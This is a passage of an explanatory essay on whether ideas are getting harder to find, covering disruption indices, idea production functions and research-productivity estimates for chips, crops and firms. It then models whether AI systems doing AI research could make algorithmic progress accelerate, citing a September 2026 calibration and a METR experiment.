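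Longer reference lists can also lower the index. Suppose authors begin to cite more works, and three of the six papers that cited only the new paper now also cite a predecessor. The index drops from 0.4 to (3 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.2, although nobody's opinion of the new paper has changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) make this argument in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Park and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using statistical controls and versions of the index that adjust for the number of references, and they still found a decline.

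A further problem is that the patent data begin in 1976. A patent from 1980 may build on inventions from the 1960s that the database leaves out. Later patents that cite both will seem to cite only the 1980 patent, which makes it look more disruptive than it was. A patent from 2005 has most of its predecessors in the database, so its score is inflated less. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024), in *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?*, corrected for this and found a much smaller decline. The original curve fits their explanation, since it falls fastest in the early years and begins to level off between 2000 and 2005.

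*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the original team's reply to Holst and colleagues, argues that some works really do cite nothing and that a decline remains after records without references are excluded or adjusted for. The evidence that disruptiveness fell is now stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. Falls of 80 to 100% are probably too large, and nobody has established the right figure. The finding that the number of highly disruptive works held steady is also uncertain, because records with missing references can easily be counted as highly disruptive.

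Evidence that does not depend on citations also suggests some decline in originality. Sarica and Luo collected about four million technical terms from US patents granted since 1976 and noted when each term first appeared. "Artificial neural network" and "unsupervised learning", for example, both entered in 1990. Over the years, new terms became closer in meaning to existing ones. Sarica and Luo expected the stock of terms to grow exponentially, because inventors can combine each new concept with all the older ones. Instead, it grew by a roughly constant number each year. This steady flow of new concepts looks like a slowdown only when compared with exponential growth or the rising number of patents.

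### Large fields and limited attention

Disruption may be falling because fields have become too large for their members to follow. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers published more papers in a subject, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already well cited, and the list of top-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to reach that list, and those that did rarely got there by gradually gaining readers.

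A field's size alone could cause this. Suppose each researcher has time to read 200 new papers a year. In a field that publishes 1,000, one researcher in five reads a given paper, and colleagues who meet have often read some of the same new work. In a field that publishes 50,000, one in 250 reads it. The larger field has more researchers, so the paper may have just as many readers in total, but they seldom know one another. The works that researchers there have read in common are mostly famous ones, so they keep citing those, and a good new idea has trouble gaining a following.

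Park and colleagues found signs of the same problem. Over time, authors and inventors cited a narrower range of work, concentrated more of their citations on the top 1% of papers and patents, and cited themselves and older work more often. Works that drew on less diverse, older or more familiar sources also tended to be less disruptive. Patents were less disruptive in fields where more of them had accumulated, as crowding would predict, but papers were more disruptive in fields with more papers.

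Crowding and idea depletion slow a field for different reasons. Idea depletion means that further improvements take more effort as a technology advances, because researchers have already found the easier ones. This would happen even if everyone in the field had read everything. Crowding happens when so many people publish at once that too few notice and build on good ideas, which may be available or even in print. A better way of finding and sharing ideas would relieve crowding but not depletion.

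Depletion and crowding are hard to separate in the data, because fields usually grow as they age. Park and colleagues doubt that depletion explains their result, since different fields are unlikely to run out of easy ideas at similar rates. This is a reasonable argument against depletion, but it supports crowding less than it seems to, because the index would also fall in all fields together if databases became more complete or authors everywhere began to write longer reference lists.

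### What AI readers would change

An AI system can read far more papers than a person can, and many copies of it can share what they find. If crowding comes from a shortage of reading time, AI should relieve much of it. Sarica and Luo similarly attribute the declining originality of new concepts partly to the limits of human cognition, and argue that creative AI could overcome those limits. However, they studied patents by human inventors, so their results do not test this proposal.

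AI systems can also add to the number of papers by writing them, as the rise in conference submissions in 2026 illustrates. The people who still decide what to fund or publish would then have even more to read. Even if it reads widely, a system trained on the existing literature may favour the same famous works that human readers do, and there is some evidence that scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics.

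A method's fame should matter less inside an AI laboratory than in academic science. If a new training method gives the same capability for less computing power, the laboratory can measure the reduction and adopt the method before it becomes well known. The type of crowding that Chu and Evans describe is therefore a weak reason to expect automated AI research to slow. Other forms of crowding could remain. A thousand copies of one model may propose similar experiments and so achieve far less than a thousand times what one copy would. A laboratory with 10,000 promising ideas and enough computing power to test 100 must also leave most untried, however well its AI systems know the literature.

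### Citations and the rate of technical progress

None of these measures tracks how fast a technology improves. The disruption index for patents in computers and communications fell from 0.30 to 0.06 between 1980 and 2010. Chips kept improving at their usual pace over that period, so even if the entire fall was real, it did not coincide with slower technical progress. Most work that makes chips faster or algorithms more efficient adds to existing methods, so it tends to score low on disruption, as Kohn and Sham's paper did.

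Counting papers leads to the opposite error. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) defined the speed of AI innovation by how often researchers post new preprints, papers made public before formal publication. In 2019 researchers posted more than three AI preprints an hour to a large public archive, over 148 times the rate in 1994. New researchers entered the field at about 175 times the rate of the 1990s. These figures show that the field grew rapidly, but they don't measure how quickly AI systems improved.

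A technology can therefore improve steadily while the disruption index falls, and it can barely improve even when researchers publish many papers about it. To find out whether improvements are getting harder to achieve, researchers need to measure research productivity, using a direct gauge of performance such as transistors per chip or crop yield.

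## How running out of easy ideas slows a field

If each improvement takes more work than the last, and researchers do the same amount of work each year, a technology improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Economists have looked for this pattern in chips, crops, medicines and companies. In most cases, a given research effort now produces a smaller percentage improvement than it once did, but economists disagree about why. If AI systems did the research, a shortage of easy ideas would still slow progress, while some of the other proposed causes would largely disappear.

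### The idea production function

Economists link research to progress with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how much it improves in a year. L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how well simultaneous effort adds up. Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how strong idea depletion is, and the constant δ sets the overall pace.

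Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the equation, and a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Paul Romer assumed this in a 1990 model of growth, partly because it made the mathematics easier, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models. Five years later, Charles Jones pointed out that the assumption did not fit the twentieth century. Between 1950 and 1987, the number of US scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold, but the growth rate of income per person did not rise nearly as much. Jones proposed a more general equation that allows β to be above zero.

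When β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless L rises too. Each doubling of the technology halves the growth that a given effort can produce if β is 1, and cuts it by three quarters if β is 2.

### A burst and a fade from one cause

Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that research effort never changes. The equation reduces to dA/dt = δ × L, so researchers add the same amount to the technology every year. If the technology starts at 100 and they add 10 a year, growth starts at 10%:

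| Year | Level of technology | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 30 | 400 | 2.5% |
| 70 | 800 | 1.25% |

Nothing went wrong in the first decade, though someone who saw only the growth rates might think something had. The same researchers worked equally hard throughout, and the same rule produced both the fast early growth and the later slowdown.

To hold growth at 10%, research effort would have to grow as fast as the technology, which means doubling about every seven years. After 30 years the field would need roughly 20 times as many researchers. Doubling effort once at the start would raise growth to 20%, but growth would fall to 6.7% after ten years. In the long run the doubling would have a level effect, leaving the technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

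Jones's lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023) show that if research effort falls at a steady rate, technology approaches a ceiling. In the slides' example, if effort shrank by 5% a year, the level of technology would never pass 300.

When steady research produces slower percentage growth, it is debatable whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research from What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% a year when they have 10 recipes and by 1% when they have 100, even though they are as inventive as ever. An essay from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a similar case in which steady research effort kept adding the same amount to crop yields, while yearly growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%.

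In the example of the cooks, β equals 1, so each researcher adds the same absolute amount as the technology advances. That amount grows if β is below 1 and shrinks if β is above 1. In all three cases, the percentage growth rate falls when research effort is fixed. People usually care about the percentage rate because they are used to computers that double in power every few years.

### Why the next improvement costs more

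One explanation for depletion comes from a model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which Jones summarises in his slides. In the model, researchers draw ideas at random, and a new idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The chance that the next idea does so is 1 in 11 after 10 draws and 1 in 1,001 after 1,000 draws.

The size of the improvement depends on how common very good ideas are. Suppose the chance that an idea exceeds some quality x is proportional to x^(−β). The quality of the best idea found after K draws then grows in proportion to K^(1/β), so doubling it takes 2^β times as many draws in total, which is twice as many if β is 1 and eight times as many if β is 3.

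This kind of depletion happens no matter who is searching. An AI system might generate ideas faster, or guess better which ones are worth testing, and either would speed up progress. But new ideas would still have to beat the best ones already found.

The equation assumes that β stays the same as a technology advances, but β may change. Jones suggests that researchers may run out of ideas altogether, that new general-purpose technologies may lead to many new ideas, or that progress may become easier as knowledge accumulates.

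### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Bloom and colleagues tested whether β is zero, as Romer had assumed. They measured output as the yearly percentage growth of a direct gauge such as crop yield. They measured effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of US men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired, even if the laboratory spent part of it on equipment. Dividing by earnings also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who tend to earn less.

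Bloom and colleagues began with the whole US economy, where research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had been roughly stable or had declined. But a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers might be spread over more products, with no more people working on each one than before. To test this, they also studied single products and firms.

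| What they measured | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
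| Wheat yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (a 1.7-fold rise) | −0.9 |
| Sales of 469 firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The figure for chips combines research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers. Many of these firms also did research that had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip, so Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of excluding it. The fall in research productivity ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold when they counted the whole industry.

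Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research productivity generally declined. The estimate for corn depends heavily on whether research on pesticides and herbicides is counted, because it grew much more slowly than research on breeding and genetic engineering. Cotton is an exception to the decline when pesticide and herbicide research is included.

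In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend after 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. However, research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in some fields may get easier before it gets harder.

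The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is less precise, since a firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Bloom and colleagues could follow 469 firms for three decades, and research productivity rose at about 12% of them. They left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but found similar declines in research productivity when they included those decades. What's New Under the Sun also describes a study that found a decline among firms in Germany and a steeper one in China. Results for individual Japanese industries were mixed.

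### The size of β

β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. In these measurements, it is about 0.2 for chips (7% divided by 35%) and more than 3 for the US economy (5% divided by 1.5%). To keep growth at the same rate, the chip industry needs about 15% more researchers each time chip density doubles, while the US would need more than ten times as many researchers if the productivity of its whole economy doubled.

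Chips therefore show the least depletion among the technologies in the table whose research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in chips fell so fast because firms expanded research so quickly. High demand for better chips made the expansion worthwhile.

The value of β also depends on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows half as fast as the count, and the same research history gives a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Likewise, an estimate of β for AI's algorithmic efficiency does not carry over to test scores or economic value unless the relationship between these measures is known.

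Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, that economists can make the equation match any history by choosing a different β for each field and period. A good match is therefore weak evidence that depletion caused the decline. This criticism is fair. It doesn't affect the measured rise in effort, but it means β may include the effects of several causes besides depletion.

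### An early estimate for machine learning

The economist Besiroglu applied a similar method to AI in a 2020 master's thesis, described in What's New Under the Sun. The thesis covered computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Besiroglu measured effort by the number of distinct authors publishing on each topic, and progress by results on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. The number of authors grew about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up, so the improvement per researcher fell.

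The thesis is mainly of historical interest, because it predates the wide use of large language models and long predates AI systems doing much AI research. Counting authors also leaves out the growth in computing power. If some of the progress came from bigger computers, researchers' ideas contributed less than the scores suggest, and research productivity fell more steeply. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as systems approach that limit, even if researchers are as productive as before. Still, the result shows that machine learning was no obvious exception, while people did the research, to the pattern in other fields.

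### The burden of knowledge

Research may also take more effort because researchers have more to learn. In *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as a field advances, people need longer before they can contribute something new. They can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and specialists must work in larger teams. He found that the age at which inventors first obtained a patent had risen and that research teams had grown. Doctorates had also become longer.

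Longer training alone would have a small effect. A researcher who starts original work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of 40 research years, or 12.5%. Specialisation could matter much more. If a problem that one person could once solve now needs a team of five, output per person falls by 80%, even if the problem is no harder for someone who knows everything the team knows.

This cause would largely disappear with AI researchers. A developer can train a model once and then run many copies, each with the same knowledge of many specialities. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on an online forum, reports signs that the burden is growing for human AI researchers, but argues that this burden would not hold back an AI system able to replace them. The copies would still have to absorb discoveries made after their training, but that should take them far less time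 than a doctorate.

Bloom and colleagues inferred β from human research, so their figures combine the depletion of easy ideas with the burden of knowledge, which includes the time people need to learn and the difficulty of working in large teams. If that burden explains much of the past decline, AI researchers would face a lower β than the table suggests. Nobody has separated the two effects precisely enough to say how much lower.

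### Who counts as a researcher

Research productivity could also seem to fall because economists count researchers who aren't working on the outcome being measured. A seed company may employ more scientists than before but ask many of them to make crops survive drought, which adds nothing to yields in a normal year. What's New Under the Sun calculates that for this to explain the whole decline in research productivity for corn, the share of research devoted to yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95%. In semiconductors, the share devoted to packing in more transistors would have to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Some shift of this kind is likely, but one that large is hard to believe.

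Missing records from the early years could have a similar effect. If economists overlooked companies that have since disappeared, they would overestimate how much research effort had grown. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including once-prominent firms such as Fairchild. Counting only today's famous companies would have been badly misleading, since Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

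The people doing research may also have changed. Fort and colleagues cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that as research expands, it draws in people with less talent for it, which temporarily lowers average productivity. Dividing spending by average graduate earnings only partly corrects for this.

Copies of the same AI model are equally capable, so adding more of them would not cause this decline in average talent. The counting problem would remain, because an AI company measuring its research productivity would have to separate AI work on better algorithms from AI work on products, safety or customer support. If it counted all of this work as research, its research productivity could seem to fall when only the mix of work had changed.

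### Whether growth is the hard part

Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. Fort and colleagues linked patents to records of almost all private US employers outside farming from 1977 onwards. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, whereas they would have expected a fall if ideas were getting harder to find. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% in the 2010s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports from an earlier version of the study that firms' ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% on average, though firms varied so much that the rise itself was uncertain.

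New patents also remained useful to the firms that held them. Sales per worker tended to grow faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, and this link did not weaken. But after about 2000, growth in sales per worker slowed across patenting firms for reasons unrelated to their own patents.

Goldschlag and Ozimek, one of whom contributed to the study, discuss what this might mean for AI in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. They suggest that more researchers failed to bring more growth because the economy had become worse at spreading and using their ideas, and they offer three possible reasons. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. The workforce has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which has reduced the number of new businesses. Large firms may also use political connections to protect themselves from competition. If this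 account is right, millions of AI researchers could produce many more ideas without a productivity boom.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar view of research from data on US manufacturing. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research capital doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s. They also argue that if research productivity had been falling by 8 to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut research spending, but firms spent more. In their account, research became more effective, but rivals' inventions also made each firm's products obsolete sooner. Bloom and colleagues' explanation for chips partly answers the point about managers, because firms may pay more for each improvement if improvements have become more valuable.

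The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Fort and colleagues divide new patents by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide percentage growth by research effort. The cooks who invent one recipe a year have steady productivity on the first measure, but on the second their productivity falls by 90% as their collection grows from 10 recipes to 100. Rising patents per dollar therefore contradict depletion only if each patent improves technology by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues make that assumption about ideas, and consider most twentieth-century patent statistics consistent with it. Fort and colleagues also report that the total stock of patents grew faster over the period they studied, which is harder to reconcile with depletion. But patent counts partly reflect legal tactics, especially in computing, and many valuable ideas are never patented.

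Goldschlag and Ozimek's explanation fits the national figures and the sales of individual firms, both of which depend on markets. It might also apply to crops, since a better seed can't raise average yields until farmers plant it. It doesn't work well for chips, because each doubling of the number of transistors on a new chip took more research than the one before, even though that number doesn't depend on how many businesses adopt the chip.

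These obstacles would still exist if AI systems did the research. But, like saturated markets, they would slow the economy's use of AI much more than AI research itself, because an AI company can start using a better training algorithm without waiting for customers, competitors or regulators.

### How growth can hold up while research productivity falls

Even where depletion is real, growth can hold steady if research effort keeps expanding, as it did in chips. The equation shows how fast the expansion must be:

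growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research effort

The fall in research productivity in chips is a poor guide to how depleted the field was, because it would have been smaller if the industry had expanded its research less. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the equation predicts that if chip companies had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Research productivity would have fallen only fourfold, but the number of transistors per chip would have grown about 1,000-fold instead of roughly 3 million-fold.

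Steady growth of this kind lasts only as long as research effort keeps expanding. According to Jones, the number of people employed in US research grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003, but by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Of the 1.3 percentage points of annual US productivity growth since the 1950s, he estimates that 0.7 came from the rising share of people who do research, 0.3 from better use of talent and other resources, and 0.3 from population growth. The first two sources can't continue forever. The share of people doing research, for example, can't exceed 100%. Jones concludes that growth must eventually slow unless something changes, and he lists AI as one possible change.

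The fixed-effort example is not a forecast for AI systems that improve AI, because their research effort could grow with the technology itself.

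## What changes when AI supplies the researchers

Companies that improved chips and seeds had to hire their researchers, so research effort grew only as fast as budgets and the supply of trained people allowed. A better AI algorithm can increase research effort directly, because the same computers can then run more AI researchers. Easy ideas still run out, but progress slows only if ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows. Evidence from other fields is mixed on which happens faster. For AI, a calculation from September 2026 estimated that the feedback from better algorithms to more research is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but plausible changes to the inputs reverse the result.

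### Research effort that grows with the technology

Suppose that AI systems do all the research in a laboratory whose computing power, C, never changes. When algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, so the laboratory can run twice as many. Research effort is therefore:

L = C × A

Ord explains that recent economic models of AI put this expression into the idea production function in place of a human workforce:

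dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, the growth rate changes only through A. It rises as the technology advances if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is therefore:

r = λ ÷ β > 1

Here r is the return to research effort, the percentage gain in technology that a 1% rise in cumulative research effort eventually produces. If r is above 1, 1% more effort improves algorithms by more than 1%, and those algorithms supply more than 1% more effort, so each round of improvement is larger than the one before. If r is below 1, each round is smaller.

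In a laboratory where λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth that a given research effort can produce by 43%, because the easier ideas are gone. But the doubling also doubles the effort, so growth rises by 15% and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If β is 1.25 instead, each doubling cuts the growth from a given effort by 58%, which is more than the extra researchers can make up for, so the next doubling takes about 19% longer.

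If the first doubling takes a year in both laboratories, the later ones take:

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 25 years |
| All ten, if research effort never grew | 344 years | 4,200 years |

Depletion occurs in both laboratories. In the first, research productivity falls steeply even as algorithms improve faster every year. In the second, progress slows, but far less than it would with a fixed number of researchers. The second laboratory still completes ten doublings in 25 years, making its algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient.

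The result also depends on λ, which measures how well simultaneous research effort adds up. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because many copies of one model try similar ideas, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.5.

Ord also uses r, but for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, λ/β is 5, while Ord's r is 1.8.

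The substitution L = C × A assumes that AI systems do all the research and that an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers. It ignores the experimental compute that extra researchers would need to test their ideas. It also leaves out any rise in the AI researchers' intelligence, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since an AI laboratory could pursue smarter systems as well as more efficient ones.

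### Population and technology before the twentieth century

Technology has increased the number of people improving it before. The economist Michael Kremer described this process in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers one million BC to 1990. In Kremer's account, a larger population produced more inventions, and better methods of getting food let the same land feed more people. For most of history, population grew until it had used up the gain, so incomes stayed low while the number of potential inventors rose. Land in this account corresponds to fixed computing power in the AI model.

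Kremer found that the growth rate of world population had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Under this pattern, if a population takes 1,000 years to double, the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with the most land and people should have advanced furthest. By about 1500 the connected continents of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

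The feedback between technology and population weakened in the twentieth century. Families had fewer children as they grew richer, so better technology no longer led to a matching rise in population or in the number of inventors. This, rather than a shortage of ideas, weakened the feedback. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

Kremer's history is evidence that feedback can outweigh depletion for a long time, but it is weak evidence. Estimates of ancient populations involve a lot of guesswork, and a few sudden jumps, such as the start of farming, could look like one smooth acceleration. The history also covers many thousands of years, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI could improve. It does suggest that the process could stop for a reason other than depletion. Population growth slowed when people chose to have fewer children. Similarly,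 research effort would no longer grow with efficiency if a company served customers with the computing power that better algorithms free up.

### Thorstad's objection

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that the explosion might not happen, because diminishing returns could make each round of improvement smaller than the last.

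The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that people who predict sustained acceleration need strong evidence for it, and that the history of research, including in the chip industry, is evidence against it.

Thorstad is right that Good skipped a step. Research productivity has fallen in so many fields that AI research would be a surprising exception. But this fall shows only that β is above zero, and feedback can still cause acceleration if β is below λ.

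Chips are a poor example for his argument. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a β of 0.2, so if λ is 1, r is 5. Even if a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, r is 2.5. With either value of r, chip progress would have accelerated strongly if the researchers had been programs running on the chips. But the researchers were people, and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of researchers, so progress did not accelerate.

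Estimates for most of the other fields support Thorstad. With λ at 1, r is about 0.9 for the sales of individual firms, 0.3 for the productivity of the US economy and 0.14 for corn yields, counting only seed research. Progress in these fields would not have accelerated even with feedback as strong as in the AI model.

Those estimates come from human research, and part of the decline they show occurred because less talented people were recruited as research expanded. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt estimates from US data for 1960–2021 that this lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53%, and that correcting for it shrinks the measured fall in research productivity by the same proportion. Copies of an AI model would avoid this problem, but a correction of that size would still leave β for the US economy well above 1.

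Thorstad has other grounds for doubt, including bottlenecks and physical limits. His argument from research productivity shows that acceleration is not automatic, but Kremer's account makes it credible that acceleration can happen despite depletion. Whether AI progress would accelerate depends on the value of r for AI research.

### Estimates of r for software and AI

When a technology grows at a steady rate, economists can estimate r by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, without measuring λ and β separately. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

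Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied several statistical methods to this problem in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They compared performance gains with the work people put in for different kinds of software, including chess engines and image recognition. Their estimates of r fell on both sides of 1, and most were very uncertain. The data for chess were unusually good, because the developers of the engine Stockfish record the changes they test, and the estimate there was somewhat below 1.

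In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models. They think r for AI software is probably above 1, in which case progress would speed up at least for a time, but they take seriously the possibility that it is lower. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that progress would slow if research effort stayed fixed, which is consistent with the evidence of depletion in other fields.

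Estimates of r are uncertain partly because researchers disagree about what counts as effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year while a laboratory's research staff doubles. If only staff counts as effort, r is 1.6. If experimental compute also counts, r is lower, because compute has grown faster than staff. An estimate based on staff alone could credit researchers with discoveries that depended on having more computers.

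### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up through its own feedback while staff and computing power stay fixed. They could not use L = C × A, since people still do much of the research. Their condition has three factors instead:

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

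They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They took r to be 1 for the first factor, on the basis that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power had each grown roughly threefold a year. They used 6.5 for the third factor, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. This figure comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms raise scores just as extra computing power does.

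With these values, one more point on the index requires about 15% better algorithms. When r is 1, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to hold the growth rate steady. So acceleration sustains itself only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

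Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

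Multiplying the three factors gives the strength of the feedback:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

This is a little under three fifths of the strength needed.

#### Weak inputs

The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely exaggerated. It also describes how much faster people do their own tasks. Research effort includes experimental compute as well, so total effort rises by less. Finally, the survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to a different model, Opus 4.8.

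Other errors may run the opposite way. A study from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. If that was also true at Anthropic, staff started from below their normal speed, and reaching four times their normal speed was more than a fourfold gain. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the later points probably added more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. They think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

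The value of r matters just as much. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. This is how the threshold changes if research effort still triples every year and the third factor stays at 6.5:

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
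|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the threshold would be almost exactly the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. At tenfold growth, the highest estimate they cite, AI would already have passed the threshold.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic progress sped up too, faster growth in effort means a lower r and a higher threshold. The calculation relies on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress and on the growth of total staff, because laboratories do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

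Together, these uncertainties are too large for the calculation to show which side of the threshold AI was on in September 2026. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure. The most valuable figures would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce.

#### Acceleration that fades

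Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because all three factors can change. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a "growth spurt" by improving only some of the algorithms a laboratory uses. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each responsible for half the cost, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by nearly half, and then progress stops until someone improves the second process.

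Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot. AI systems are likely to help most where checking results takes little time and compute, as when they make existing code run faster, and least where a test requires a long and expensive training run.

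In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents had rapidly diminishing returns when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. They may have quickly found the easy improvements and then struggled with the rest. If this were typical of AI research, running more copies would add much less than L = C × A implies. However, the curve for the agents' progress came from a single run on one narrow task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents could not.

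Algorithms could also improve faster without a comparable change in the wider economy. An AI system might become very good at improving measurable parts of AI research while remaining weak at work whose quality is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Feedback through chips and revenue

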